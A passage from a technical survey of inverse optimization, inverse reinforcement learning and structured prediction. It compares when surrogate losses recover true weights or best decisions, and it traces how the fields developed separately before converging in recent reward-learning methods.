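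- A trip on B has a loss of 1 − s.
- A trip on A or C has a loss of 1 + s.

The expected loss is 0.45(1 − s) + 0.55(1 + s) = 1 + 0.1s, which is smallest at s = 0. Moving θ away from zero in any other direction doesn't lower it either. Any small change from θ = 0 that puts one route ahead lowers the loss on that route's trips by its lead over the runner-up, and raises the loss on all other trips by at least as much. The change can lower the expected loss only if that route has more than half of the trips. Here no route does, so the method returns θ = 0 however much data it has, even though B is clearly the most popular route.

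In the previous calculation B had 57.6% of trips, and the hinge loss is smallest at (1,1), which matches the true weights only by coincidence. If the true weights were (1, 1.5), B would have 59% of trips and the minimum would still be at (1,1). The margin of 1 sets both of B's leads, so the loss recovers the decision but not θ.

Statisticians call a surrogate loss, which is easy to minimize and stands in for the loss that matters, Fisher consistent if minimizing it over the whole population, with no limit on the model, also minimizes the loss that matters. In the three-route example, two weights can produce any pair of cost differences, so the model is already unlimited. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, credit the rule about one half to Liu's *Fisher consistency of multicategory support vector machines* (2007), which covers the case where every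 mistake counts equally. They extend it to any case where Δ, the error that also sets the margin, is a distance. The hinge loss then finds the best decision whenever one decision has a probability of at least one half.

Without a dominant decision, whether the hinge loss is consistent depends on Δ. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that with more than two outputs, the hinge loss can be consistent only if Δ is a distance and every three outputs have a meeting point, an output that lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. Counting every mistake as 1 fails this test, because a path from A to C through B would have length 2, not 1. Common choices in structured prediction also fail, including the number of wrong labels in a sequence when each label has more than two possible values. Any distance measured along the branches of a tree passes, and they prove that the hinge loss is consistent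 for these distances.

The simplest tree is a line. If the routes lie on it in the order A, B, C and Δ is the number of steps between them, mistaking A for C counts as 2. With B still at 45%, the loss for a trip on A or C is now 2 for all s up to 1, and the expected loss becomes 1.55 − 0.45s. Its minimum is 1.1, at (1,1), so the method selects B. The data and model are the same as before, with only the margin between A and C changed.

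A different Δ also changes which decision is best. If travellers took A and C on 40% of trips each and B on 20%, B would be the best prediction under the step distance because it is never more than one step from the option they took.

Minimizing the hinge loss may not keep the error low. The loss is an upper bound on the error, but Nowak-Vila and colleagues point out that this bound is usually far from tight. In the 45% example with a margin of 1 for every mistake, always predicting B is wrong on 55% of trips, but the hinge loss at (1,1) is 1.1, higher than the loss of 1 at zero.

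They also analyze two replacements. The restricted-max-margin loss limits the maximization inside the hinge loss and is consistent for more choices of Δ, including the one that counts every mistake as 1. The max-min-margin loss, the subject of *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020), is consistent for every Δ. In cost notation it is

θ·x̂ + max over q of [lowest expected error of any prediction under q − expected cost under q],

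where q ranges over all probability distributions on the decisions. For the 45% example with equal mistakes, it falls from 0.67 at θ = 0 to 0.55 at (1,1), which is exactly the share of trips that B fails to predict. The extra minimization inside the maximum makes it harder to compute than the hinge loss.

### What SPO+ needs from the costs

For the SPO+ loss, the truth to recover is instead the mean cost vector in each context. Liu and Grigas restate a theorem by Elmachtoub and Grigas that gives conditions under which SPO+ is Fisher consistent, with this mean as the only minimizer of the expected loss. The theorem requires the feasible set to have an interior, the mean cost vector to have a single best decision, and the costs to follow a continuous distribution over all possible vectors that is symmetric about its mean.

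The theorem covers exact minimization over the whole population, but a planner with finite data can only get close to the minimum. Liu and Grigas therefore study the calibration function, which gives how small the excess SPO+ loss must be to keep the excess regret below a chosen level. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien had studied calibration for structured prediction in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (2017).

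Symmetry and continuity of the cost distribution are not enough to give a useful calibration function. In a scaled version of Liu and Grigas's counterexample, the feasible set is a diamond with corners (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and the cost vector is close to (9,0) or (−7,0) with equal probability. The mean cost vector is (1,0), and predicting it leads to the best decision, (−1,0), with an average cost of −1. Predicting (0,1) leads to the decision (0,−1), with an average cost of 0. As the costs concentrate on the two points, the average SPO+ losses of both predictions approach 16. The mean has the lower loss, but the difference can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed accuracy in training ensures the better decision.

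Liu and Grigas exclude such cases by requiring the cost distribution to be at least a fixed fraction of a normal distribution everywhere. If the mean cost also belongs to the class of models, the excess regret of SPO+ after n records is then at most of order

- n^(−1/4) when the feasible set is a polytope;
- n^(−1/2) when it is a smooth, curved set, under somewhat different assumptions about the costs.

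Halving the first bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the second. Least squares has the faster rate even on polytopes, and Liu and Grigas leave open whether SPO+ can match it.

The guarantee for polytopes also weakens when the set is thin. It contains the factor

(1 + 2√3 × diameter/width)^(1−d),

where d is the number of cost components. The triangle of routes is eight times as long as it is wide, so the factor is about 1/29. A set with the same proportions and ten cost components would have a factor below 10⁻¹³. These are worst-case bounds, and SPO+ did much better in simulations. On portfolios of 50 assets with a curved constraint, it matched least squares when the true relationship was nearly linear and beat it when the relationship was strongly curved, both with linear models and with a small neural network.

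### Matching the average decision

When a Fenchel-Young loss with a linear cost is minimized, the average gradient is zero, so the average prediction equals the average observation. The observer's estimate of the weights is right when the regularized prediction under the true weights equals the true average decision.

The logistic loss does this for logit noise. In the 57.6% example, only the true weights (1,1) reproduce the average delay and toll, so maximum likelihood recovers both their ratio and their scale. In the 45% example, if the noise is again logit, maximum likelihood returns (0.49, 0.49), whereas the hinge loss returned zero.

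The suboptimality loss has no regularizer, and the average (2.00, 1.42) lies inside the triangle, so only θ = 0 makes it optimal. Fixing one of the weights at a nonzero value rules out θ = 0, and the best fit is then a θ for which more than one decision is optimal.

A quadratic regularizer on the route probabilities can match the shares but gives the wrong weights. For logit choices with true weights (1, 1), it returns about (0.36, 0.36), which has the right ratio but the wrong scale. For true weights (1, 1.5), it returns (0.31, 0.39), a ratio of 1.25 instead of 1.5. B is still the best choice under both estimates, so the loss recovers the best decision here but not the true weights.

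Li and colleagues use a quadratic regularizer of strength λ on the decision itself and aim mainly for good decisions. Their theory excludes small cost vectors and assumes that in every context some allowed weights make the regularized solution equal the average observed decision, which they acknowledge could be a strong assumption. They derive an explicit finite-sample bound only for feasible sets shaped like a ball. The bias from regularization adds a term proportional to λ² to the bound, and the sampling error, which weak regularization magnifies, adds a term proportional to 1/λ. If the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, the best λ shrinks like n^(−1/6) and the bound like n^(−1/3).

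In *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*, Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019) develop calibration bounds for losses that estimate probabilities, including the one used for conditional random fields. With these losses, the observer first estimates how likely each output is and then chooses the prediction with the lowest expected error, two steps that the hinge loss combines. The same probabilities can therefore be used with different choices of Δ.

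### When the noise model is wrong

Maximum likelihood succeeds in these examples because the travellers follow the logit model. That model assumes mistakes become rare as more is at stake, which may not be true of a tired or distracted traveller.

Suppose a traveller whose true weights are 1 on delay and 1.5 on toll repeatedly chooses whether to pay one unit of toll to save 1, 2 or 10 units of delay, each equally often. Paying is wrong in the first case and right in the other two. The traveller chooses correctly 80% of the time, whatever is at stake. To account for a 20% error rate even when paying saves ten units of delay, the logit model has to shrink the weights. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood settles at about 0.20 on delay and 0.36 on toll, a ratio of 1.83 instead of the true 1.5. A navigation service using these weights would advise against paying one unit of toll to save 1.7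 units of delay, although the traveller would gain 0.2 by paying.

Without the ten-unit offer, the fitted ratio would be exactly 1.5. That offer is the easiest choice, and it distorts the fit because the model treats errors on easy choices as strong evidence. The suboptimality loss does no better. With the delay weight fixed at 1, it is smallest at a ratio of 2, where the second offer is a tie. Minimizing the number of wrong predictions, with ties counted as wrong, allows any ratio between 1 and 2. This range includes the true ratio, and every ratio in it gives the right advice on the three offers, but they disagree about an offer to save 1.7 units.

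The Bayesian method of Chan and colleagues estimates a probability distribution over θ instead of a single value. They prove that this distribution concentrates around the true weights as data grow, whether the noise is in the decision or in the objective, provided that the problems vary enough and the assumed noise distribution is correct. In their simulations, regions built to contain the true weights with a given probability did so at about that rate. If the noise model is wrong, the theorem no longer applies, and a narrow region shows only that the data point to one set of weights under that model.

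| Loss | What it recovers with unlimited data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or variational-inequality violation, squared | neither θ nor the best decisions in general | can fail even with mean-zero errors and a correct model |
| Squared distance to the observed decision | θ, and therefore decisions | mean-zero errors in the decisions, varied problems, no ties; NP-hard to minimize |
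| Suboptimality loss | θ if errors in the decisions have mean zero; often a tie if the choices themselves vary | linear cost, zero excluded, negative losses kept, varied problems |
| Structured hinge loss | the best decision, but not θ | Δ is a distance and one decision has at least half the probability, or Δ is a distance on a tree |
| Max-min-margin loss | the best decision, but not θ | none on Δ; unlimited model |
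| SPO+ loss | the mean costs, and therefore decisions | recorded costs, symmetric and continuous around their mean; a unique best decision; a model that can fit the mean |
| Least squares on costs | the mean costs, and therefore decisions | recorded costs; a model that can fit the mean |
| Fenchel-Young loss with a quadratic term on the decision | decisions, as λ shrinks; θ if different weights lead to different decisions | mean-zero errors, cost vectors not too small, average decisions within the model's reach |
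| Logistic loss (maximum likelihood) | θ, including its scale | logit noise, features that vary enough to separate the weights |

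## How the literatures stayed apart, and when they began to meet

Many of these losses have more than one name because researchers in different fields developed them separately. In a preprint of their survey, Chan and colleagues write that inverse reinforcement learning "evolved in parallel with inverse optimization" and became a distinct body of methods and applications. Work on structured prediction also had little connection to inverse optimization. As late as January 2024, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues listed a connection between the two as one of their paper's contributions, although one of the methods they connected, maximum margin planning, dated from 2006.

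### What the reference lists contain

How often a leading survey of one field cites the others is a rough measure of their separation. Of the 142 references in the published survey of inverse optimization by Chan and colleagues, four are on inverse reinforcement learning and none is on structured prediction. The four are Russell's 1998 paper, Ng and Russell's paper on algorithms, Abbeel and Ng's paper on apprenticeship learning, and Arora and Doshi's survey.

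The 2021 journal version of Arora and Doshi's survey has 102 references, none of them from the operations research literature on inverse optimization. The closest are a few works on inverse optimal control and one on inferring what several players want from their joint behavior. At least six references deal with structured prediction, including maximum margin planning and Neu and Szepesvári's work on parsers. Inverse reinforcement learning and structured prediction were therefore in contact with each other, while operations research remained separate. The two surveys share only three references, all early papers on inverse reinforcement learning.

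These counts depend on where one draws the boundaries between subjects, and the works were classified mainly by their titles. Counting the two papers on inverse Markov decision processes in the inverse optimization survey as inverse reinforcement learning would raise that subject's total from four to six.

They also depend on which document one reads. Chan and colleagues discuss inverse reinforcement learning in the main text of the preprint, but for publication they moved the discussion to an electronic companion, an online supplement with its own list of 28 references. Eleven of these are on inverse reinforcement learning, including maximum margin planning and the 2008 maximum entropy paper, neither of which is in the main list. Together, the article and the companion cite 157 different works, of which 11 (7%) are on inverse reinforcement learning.

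Authors may cite a work without seeing a connection between the fields. The companion cites a 2005 paper by Taskar and colleagues on structured prediction, but only as an example of inverse reinforcement learning. Authors may also leave out work they know. Arora and Doshi deliberately limited their survey to inverse reinforcement learning and refer readers elsewhere for inverse optimal control. Two surveys also cannot represent two whole fields, and a citation network of all their papers would be much stronger evidence.

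### Ideas that appeared twice

The table lists ideas that appeared in one field and later in another. The dates give the order of publication but do not show that the later researchers worked independently.

| Idea | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an objective subject to linear optimality conditions | Burton and Toint, 1992 (operations research) | Ng and Russell, 2000 (inverse reinforcement learning) |
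| Adding only the most violated inequality | Burton and Toint, 1992 (operations research) | Tsochantaridis and colleagues, 2005 (structured prediction) |
| Exponential choice model for sequences of decisions | Rust, 1987 (economics) | Ziebart and colleagues, 2010 (inverse reinforcement learning) |
| Inferring the rewards in a Markov decision process | Ng and Russell, 2000 (inverse reinforcement learning) | Erkin and colleagues, 2010 (operations research) |
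| Updating weights by the difference between predicted and observed decisions | Collins, 2002 (structured prediction) | Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider, 2017 (operations research) |
| A margin that grows with the distance between decisions | Taskar and colleagues, 2003 (structured prediction) | Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, 2023 (operations research) |

Variants of the perceptron also recur across the literatures. MWAL, its multiplicative counterpart, dates from 2007, and Chan and colleagues describe a similar rule in later work on inverse optimization by Bärmann and co-authors.

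Learning from failures as well as successes may also belong in the table. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson published *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* in 2016. Three years later, the study of cancer care pathways used a similar idea in inverse optimization. As Chan and colleagues explain, its first stage finds costs that make the pathways recommended by experts as close to optimal as possible. Many cost vectors may do this equally well, so the second stage chooses among them to make the paths of patients who survived nearly optimal and the paths of patients who died far from optimal.

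Two versions of an idea could go unconnected for decades. Sanghvi and colleagues proved that Rust's algorithm and maximum causal entropy are equivalent in 2021, 34 years after Rust's study. Some ideas, though, were borrowed openly, as when Ratliff and colleagues took their margin from structured prediction.

### Four explanations

Different data may partly explain why the fields stayed apart, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from policies or trajectories, and inverse optimization usually starts from single decisions, but a route through a road network fits both descriptions. Chan and colleagues report on a recommendation system for long-haul truck drivers in the Swedish forest industry, which Rönnqvist and co-authors described in 2017. The drivers supplied their preferred routes, and the researchers fitted weights for factors such as fuel, road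 quality and safety by minimizing the suboptimality loss. Ziebart and colleagues had done nearly the same for Pittsburgh taxi drivers in 2008, using inverse reinforcement learning.

A second explanation, that inverse reinforcement learning aims to imitate an expert while inverse optimization aims to estimate what the expert wants, is only partly right, because researchers in both fields have done both. Ng and Russell proposed their method partly as a way to find out what a natural system optimizes. In cancer radiotherapy, planners traditionally choose weights for competing goals, such as a high dose to the tumour and a low dose to healthy organs, then inspect the resulting plan and adjust the weights. In 2014, Chan and co-authors used inverse optimization to infer these weights from past treatments, so that new plans would need less adjustment by hand. Arora and Doshi describe a similar use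 of inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to train a helicopter to fly aerobatic manoeuvres.

The fields also use different tools. These diverged only after the fields were already separate, so they can't have caused the separation, though they probably helped to maintain it. Ng and Russell used linear programming in 2000, as Ahuja and Orlin did a year later, and Syed and colleagues were still using it in 2008. Later work on inverse reinforcement learning relied more on likelihoods, gradients and neural networks. Chan and colleagues attribute part of this change to the size of many sequential problems, which have too many optimality conditions to write down.

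The separation may also have made useful tools harder to find. In 2021, Arora and Doshi wrote that existing methods did not scale well beyond a few dozen states or ten actions. This was too pessimistic, at least for problems with known transitions, since the linear programme of Syed and colleagues had already handled a far larger grid. Arora and Doshi suggested studying cuckoo search, particle swarms and the firefly algorithm, general search methods that do not require a convex problem. But with a linear reward and known transitions, the problem can be made convex, and operations researchers had ways to solve such problems without listing every constraint. The operations research methods may still need to solve a large planning problem many times.

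The fourth explanation, that the fields published in different places, fits the reference lists best. Of the 142 references in Chan and colleagues, 31 appeared in journals of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Only one of the 102 references in Arora and Doshi did, and it is about the difficulty of controlling several agents, not about inferring objectives. These figures can't establish a cause, because researchers choose journals that their colleagues already read. Readers also had few general guides to inverse optimization. Chan and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey, Heuberger's from 2004, which covers selected problems with yes-or-no variables.

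Terminology probably also kept the literatures apart. Arora and Doshi describe inverse optimal control as learning a mapping from states to actions, without necessarily recovering a reward. This description does not fit Kalman's 1964 paper, which looked for costs, or a paper they cite with "deep inverse optimal control" in its title, which trains a neural network to represent the cost. Readers who followed this definition would have had little reason to look in control theory for methods of learning rewards.

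### Where the problems really differed

The separation was partly reasonable, because much of inverse optimization concerns design, where the "observed" decision is a target that nobody has chosen yet. For example, Chan and colleagues describe a government that knows a trucking company's costs and looks for the smallest total toll that would keep the company's hazardous cargo on the lowest-risk routes. Such problems involve no demonstrations to imitate and no hidden preferences to estimate, so methods for learning from noisy behaviour are of little use.

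Operations researchers also infer constraints, sometimes from data that a demonstration would not contain. Birge, Hortaçsu and Pavlin (2017) recovered the limits of an electricity network from market records. According to Chan and colleagues, these records included the amounts of electricity produced and used, the price at each location, and the multipliers on the network's constraints. In most inverse problems, the observer has to solve for the multipliers.

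Inverse reinforcement learning faces difficulties that a route planner with a complete map does not. Arora and Doshi cite a 2015 study by Bogert and Doshi in which a robot learns the preferences and route of patrolling robots so that it can get past them. The observing robot sees only part of the patrol and also has to estimate how the patrollers' actions move them. An inverse linear programme that assumes a known feasible set and a fully observed decision doesn't cover this case.

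In structured prediction, there may be no preferences to recover at all, since the weights only need to produce the right outputs.

### Surveys that connect the fields

The first of these surveys, *From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning: A historical review* (Ab Azar, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi, 2020), connected inverse reinforcement learning with control theory rather than operations research. It appeared in a control journal, and Arora and Doshi refer readers to it for inverse optimal control.

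In a survey of inverse optimization and a companion paper, Chan and colleagues note that early inverse reinforcement learning is fundamentally similar to the inverse Markov decision processes of operations research, and they suggest adapting its methods for inverse optimization. They also identify a weakness that the two fields share, the risk of a degenerate objective.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues made a more precise connection by specifying when their training problem becomes maximum margin planning. In those cases, readers can use the same algorithm for both problems, without having to work out which results carry over, as they would if they knew only that the two fields were similar.

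By 2026, inverse reinforcement learning could appear in a survey as a standard example of inverse optimization. In *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Dong (2026) sorts 30 applications by type of optimization problem, and inverse reinforcement learning is the only one listed under inverse optimization. Dong labels it an "explicit formulation", meaning that the original work, here Ng and Russell's, already stated the problem in this form or one that clearly matches it.

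Dong presents an optimization programme that combines ideas from several fields. Its constraints are Ng and Russell's optimality conditions for a Markov decision process, and it adds a margin of 1, slack variables and a penalty on the squared length of the weights, as in structured prediction. Dong warns that the inferred goals may not be ethically acceptable.

This classification is limited evidence that the fields have merged. Dong had already published on inverse optimization, so the connection again came from the inverse optimization side. The programme also covers only finite processes with known transitions and a single demonstrated policy, which leaves out much of the work since 2008.

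Sorting methods by type of optimization problem can also separate those that learn from similar data. Dong places a version of direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, under distributionally robust optimization. The placement makes sense because this version protects against changes in the preference data, but a reader who looked only under inverse optimization would miss it.

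## Inverse optimization methods tried on demonstrations, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, several research groups have used inverse optimization to learn from demonstrations. During training, their methods must either solve a forward problem many times or find a way to avoid it. How each group handled this largely determined what its method could learn.

### A controller trained with the suboptimality loss

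Control problems are hard to invert because each action affects the ones after it. In *Learning for Control* (2021), Akhtar and co-authors avoided this difficulty by learning a function Q(s,u), the long-run cost of taking action u in state s. The forward problem is then to minimize Q over the actions permitted now. Dimanidis, Ok and Mohajerin Esfahani (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization*, built on this approach with

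Q(s,u) = u·Mu + 2s·Nu,

where the matrices M and N are unknown. They require M to be at least as large as the identity matrix, which rules out Q = 0. Since Q is linear in M and N, the suboptimality loss is convex in them.

With one state variable, one input and M = 1, the cost is u² + 2nsu. Without limits on the input, the best action is −ns and the loss is (û + ns)², so fitting n is ordinary least squares. This is also the cost that made any of Kalman's control laws optimal by restating the law. Limits on the input can change the result. If u must lie between −1 and 1 and the expert chooses −1 at s = 2, every n of at least 0.5 has zero loss, whereas least squares gives exactly 0.5.

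This method therefore learns a value function, not a reward, and Q would change if the system's dynamics changed. Recovering the cost takes a further step, which *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) performs for linear systems with a convex programme that returns the cost's weights on the state, given its weights on the input.

Other ways of imitating controllers either make the training problem non-convex or require more computation. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) learned a system's dynamics by differentiating through the controller, and half of its eight trials got stuck in local minima. *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss* (Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) built a loss from a known objective, but computing it exactly requires solving the control problem for every new sample.

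Dimanidis and colleagues also improved the demonstrations before imitating them. They compared recorded movements with a simple model's predictions to infer past disturbances, then computed what the best response would have been. They trained a controller to imitate this response using information available at the time. On a simulated four-rotor drone pushed by an unknown oscillating force, the controller learned from 3,000 samples. Conservative Q-learning, a standard method for learning from recorded data, did not have the model and needed about ten times as many samples to match the controller's performance.

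For two simulated walking robots, the researchers had no simple model, so they imitated the recorded actions directly. The table shows scores at the end of training, with five reinforcement learning methods as baselines:

| Robot and samples | Recorded behaviour | Inverse optimization | Range of baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 5,000 | 47.2 | 45.9 | 4.1 to 50.9 |
| Hopper, 1 million | 44.3 | 51.7 | 59.1 to 84.7 |
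| Walker, 10,000 | 65.9 | 42.2 | 1.1 to 54.4 |
| Walker, 1 million | 62.1 | 71.8 | 81.1 to 85.4 |

When trained on all the data, inverse optimization scored lowest on both robots. Its advantage is its small size. On the walker, it had 9,390 parameters, while the baselines had between 215,814 and 1,320,672. It also learned without the recorded rewards that the baselines used.

Dimanidis and colleagues also report the best score at any point in training. For the hopper with 5,000 samples, this was 83.8, while the final score was 45.9, close to that of the recorded behaviour. The controller may have become mediocre by fitting mediocre behaviour more closely, although the 83.8 is partly luck because it is the best of 100 evaluations.

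### A set of rewards from recorded trajectories

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, kept the full sequential problem and estimated rewards. The observer has N recorded trajectories of H steps but doesn't know the transition probabilities or the expert's policy. The method estimates both by counting visits and moves, and lets these estimates violate the flow constraints by at most ε_x in total.

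In the dual problem, this allowance becomes a penalty on large values. A reward between −1 and 1 belongs to the estimated set if some v satisfies

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s)v(s) + ε_x max |v(s)| − r·d̂_E ≤ ε_g

and the estimated version of v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′) for every pair the expert visited. Here d̂_E is the expert's estimated occupancy measure and ε_g is the permitted duality gap. Because a linear programme can express all these conditions, the set is a polyhedron, and the observer can easily add constraints or search it for a particular reward.

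The error bound compares the expert with policies that visit no state-action pair more than B times as often as the expert does. With high probability, under any reward in the set, the expert's return is lower than theirs by at most roughly

ε_g + (1 + B)γ^H + B√(2|S||A| log(2/δ)/N),

where |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs and δ sets the confidence level. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, γ = 0.95, H = 20 and B = 100, so the second term alone is 36, although returns on this scale cannot differ by more than 2. With 20 pairs and δ = 0.1, reducing the second and third terms to 0.1 each would take trajectories of 135 steps and about 120 million of them.

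The guarantee also fails for actions the expert never takes, because the method assigns them a reward of zero. In the two-state process, where the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 with action b, a reward of −1 for b and −1 in state 2 passes the test. But the expert would do better by staying in state 1 with action a, which earns zero.

The zero reward is always in the set. To avoid selecting it, Kim and colleagues maximize how much more reward the expert earns than a baseline policy that acts at random, an approach they used again in 2026. A smaller ε_g requires the expert to be closer to optimal, but if ε_g is too small, only trivial rewards may remain.

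The tests used random processes with ten states and two actions, which gave rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 in every state. The expert took the better action only 52% of the time. Across 200 runs at each sample size, the linear programme generally came closer to the optimal behaviour than a maximum likelihood method. Because the same action was better in every state, the true optimal policy never required giving up immediate reward for more later.

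### Human comparisons as constraints

People can also say which of two trajectories they prefer. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the discounted visit counts of the preferred and rejected trajectories, each comparison adds one linear constraint,

r·ψ₂ − r·ψ₁ ≤ ε_r.

A positive ε_r tolerates some contradictions, while a negative one requires the preferred trajectory to win by a margin. In the experiments, adding comparisons to demonstrations improved the recovered rewards, and graded answers helped more than simple choices.

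Kim and colleagues construct a case in which maximum likelihood ranks actions incorrectly. Of three actions, 3 is the best, followed by 2 and then 1, and people always choose the better action in a pair. They often compare 1 with 2, rarely compare 2 with 3, and never compare 1 with 3. The likelihood method assumes that people make random errors, and it limits the length of the reward vector. It therefore uses most of that length to separate 1 from 2, and ranks 2 first. The proof assumes about 40 comparisons of 1 with 2 for each comparison of 2 with 3, but direct calculation shows that a ratio of 4.4 is enough to produce this error. The linear programme needs only one comparison of 2 with 3 to rank 3 above 2, provided the programme requires a margin.

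The weakness of constraints is that they ignore how many people hold each preference. If 90 people prefer option 3 to option 2 and ten prefer 2 to 3, the two resulting constraints only require the rewards to be within ε_r of each other. In the paper's test against likelihood on comparisons alone, the simulated people never made errors, which favoured the linear programme.

Kim and colleagues also bound how often a reward that fits all the comparisons will fail on a new one. With 1,000 comparisons, the bound is about 4% at 95% confidence. However, the proof assumes the reward was fixed before anyone saw the comparisons, so the bound doesn't apply to a reward chosen to fit them. When there are more unknown rewards than comparisons, an observer can often find a reward that fits even random answers.

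### Combining imperfect demonstrators

In 2026, Kim and colleagues dropped the assumption that any demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator k has a declared upper limit, ε_k, on how far their return falls short of the best possible return. The feasible reward set contains the nonnegative rewards that sum to 1 and satisfy every demonstrator's limit.

For example, suppose two travellers both have true weights of (0.5, 0.5), under which routes A, B and C cost 2, 1.5 and 2. One always takes A and the other always takes C, so each takes a route that costs 0.5 more than the best one. If the observer knows the size of this gap, the first traveller's choice implies that the toll weight is at least 0.5, and the second's implies that it is at most 0.5. Together, the two choices determine the weights exactly and identify B as the best route, although neither traveller takes it.

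Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards. The set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's level is lower than their shortfall under some reward still in the set. A simpler sufficient condition is that the level is below p/n, where p is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that nobody visited before, and n is the number of pairs already visited. For example, if p is 10% and n is 20, any level below 0.005 shrinks the set.

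Two more theorems bound how suboptimal the truly optimal policy can look under any reward in the set. The first bound is the distance between the optimal occupancy measure and some mixture of the demonstrators' measures, plus the mixture's average level. This bound is useful only if some mixture comes close to optimal behaviour.

The second theorem does not need a near-optimal demonstrator. Let d* be the optimal occupancy measure and d_k that of demonstrator k. Take a bad reward r, under which d* falls short by more than δ, and a reward r′ under which d* is optimal. Demonstrator k's shortfall under r is then

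(shortfall of d* under r) + (r − r′)·(d* − d_k) + (shortfall of d_k under r′).

The first term exceeds δ. If the second is not negative and the third is at least ε_k − δ, the sum exceeds ε_k, so demonstrator k rules out r. If each bad reward is ruled out this way by at least one demonstrator, the optimal policy falls short by at most δ under any reward that remains.

For rewards on individual state-action pairs, δ cannot reach zero if every declared level is positive. Every demonstrator loses very little reward under a nearly constant reward function that slightly favours the wrong behaviour, so that function stays in the set. This problem does not arise for the travellers because only zero weights on delay and toll make all three routes equally good.

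Kim and colleagues also prove that two older approaches can have a large error even when their own first bound is arbitrarily small. For maximum entropy, they combine one demonstrator who almost always picks the better of two actions with several who always pick the worse one and have a declared level of 1. That level excludes no reward, so the poor demonstrators don't affect the feasible set, but they still affect the likelihood. If the model assigns everyone the standard noise level, two poor demonstrators are enough to make the worse action's estimated reward about 0.7 higher than the better action's.

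In the ranking example, the best demonstrator and two mediocre ones are each ranked above a bad one, but the best is never compared with the mediocre ones. Maximum likelihood assigns all the reward to the action that the mediocre demonstrators usually take. A single comparison between the best demonstrator and a mediocre one could correct this. The feasible-set method has more information here because it is given the best demonstrator's level, which is zero.

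The main experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts. The table shows how far the optimal policy fell short under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single shortcut | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
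| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second case, the feasible set combined knowledge that no single demonstrator had. The maximum entropy method may have been at a disadvantage because its rewards had to add up to 1 and its noise level was fixed. Together, these constraints limit how consistent a demonstrator's choices can be under the model.

### When a declared level is wrong

The recovery theorems assume that the declared levels do not exclude the true reward. The two travellers show what can happen otherwise:

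| Declared level for A traveller | Declared level for C traveller | Toll weight ÷ delay weight | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.5 (correct) | 1 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 to 1.5 | B, or C near the lower end |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | no solution | none |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.2 | A, tied with B at 2 |

Levels that are too high keep the true weights but leave more alternatives, while levels that are too low exclude them. In the third row, the observer notices the problem because no weights remain. In the last row, the observer wrongly trusts the first traveller completely and recommends A, with no warning of the mistake.

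When every state-action pair has its own reward, the set of rewards that satisfy the declared levels is never empty, so an empty set can no longer warn that the levels are wrong. This is because a constant reward makes every demonstrator optimal and so satisfies any levels. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous levels and lowering them while monitoring constraint violations and performance on validation data. Since a constant reward violates no constraints, only the validation data can reliably show that the levels are too low, and these data must come from a source that does not depend on the same levels.

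### Learning from correct answers

A mathematics question may have millions of correct written solutions, but a training set usually contains only one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study how to learn to give a correct answer that need not match the demonstrated one. This problem is a single-step version of learning from demonstrations and a form of inverse optimization in which the learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct.

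Maximum likelihood fits a model to how often the demonstrator gives each answer. This works if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known class. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to such a class, and they prove that maximum likelihood can then fail. One reason is that the objective is degenerate, since a rule that accepts every answer is compatible with all the demonstrations but gives no guidance on new questions.

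Their own learner has an error of order log|R|/m after m correct demonstrations, where |R| is the number of candidate rules. It resembles a 2007 method by Syed and Schapire for learning from demonstrations, whose error bound shrinks only like 1/√m. The new rate is still far from practical for large networks because, according to the paper, log|R| can be as high as 32 times the number of parameters, or 32 billion for a network with a billion parameters.

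Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, combined this work with online inverse optimization to handle infinitely many possible rewards. The algorithm covers them with finite lists of candidates, one list for each level of accuracy, and then repeats three steps:

1. Each candidate votes, with its current weight, for every action it considers nearly optimal. The learner takes the action with the most support.
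2. The learner sees the demonstrated action and deletes every candidate that did not vote for it.
3. Candidates that voted for the demonstrated action but not for the learner's double their weight.

The total weight never grows, because the learner's action had at least as much support as the demonstrated one. On each list, a candidate close to the truth remains and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes an error larger than that list's accuracy, so such errors can happen only a limited number of times. A candidate that accepts everything does no harm, because it adds the same support to every action.

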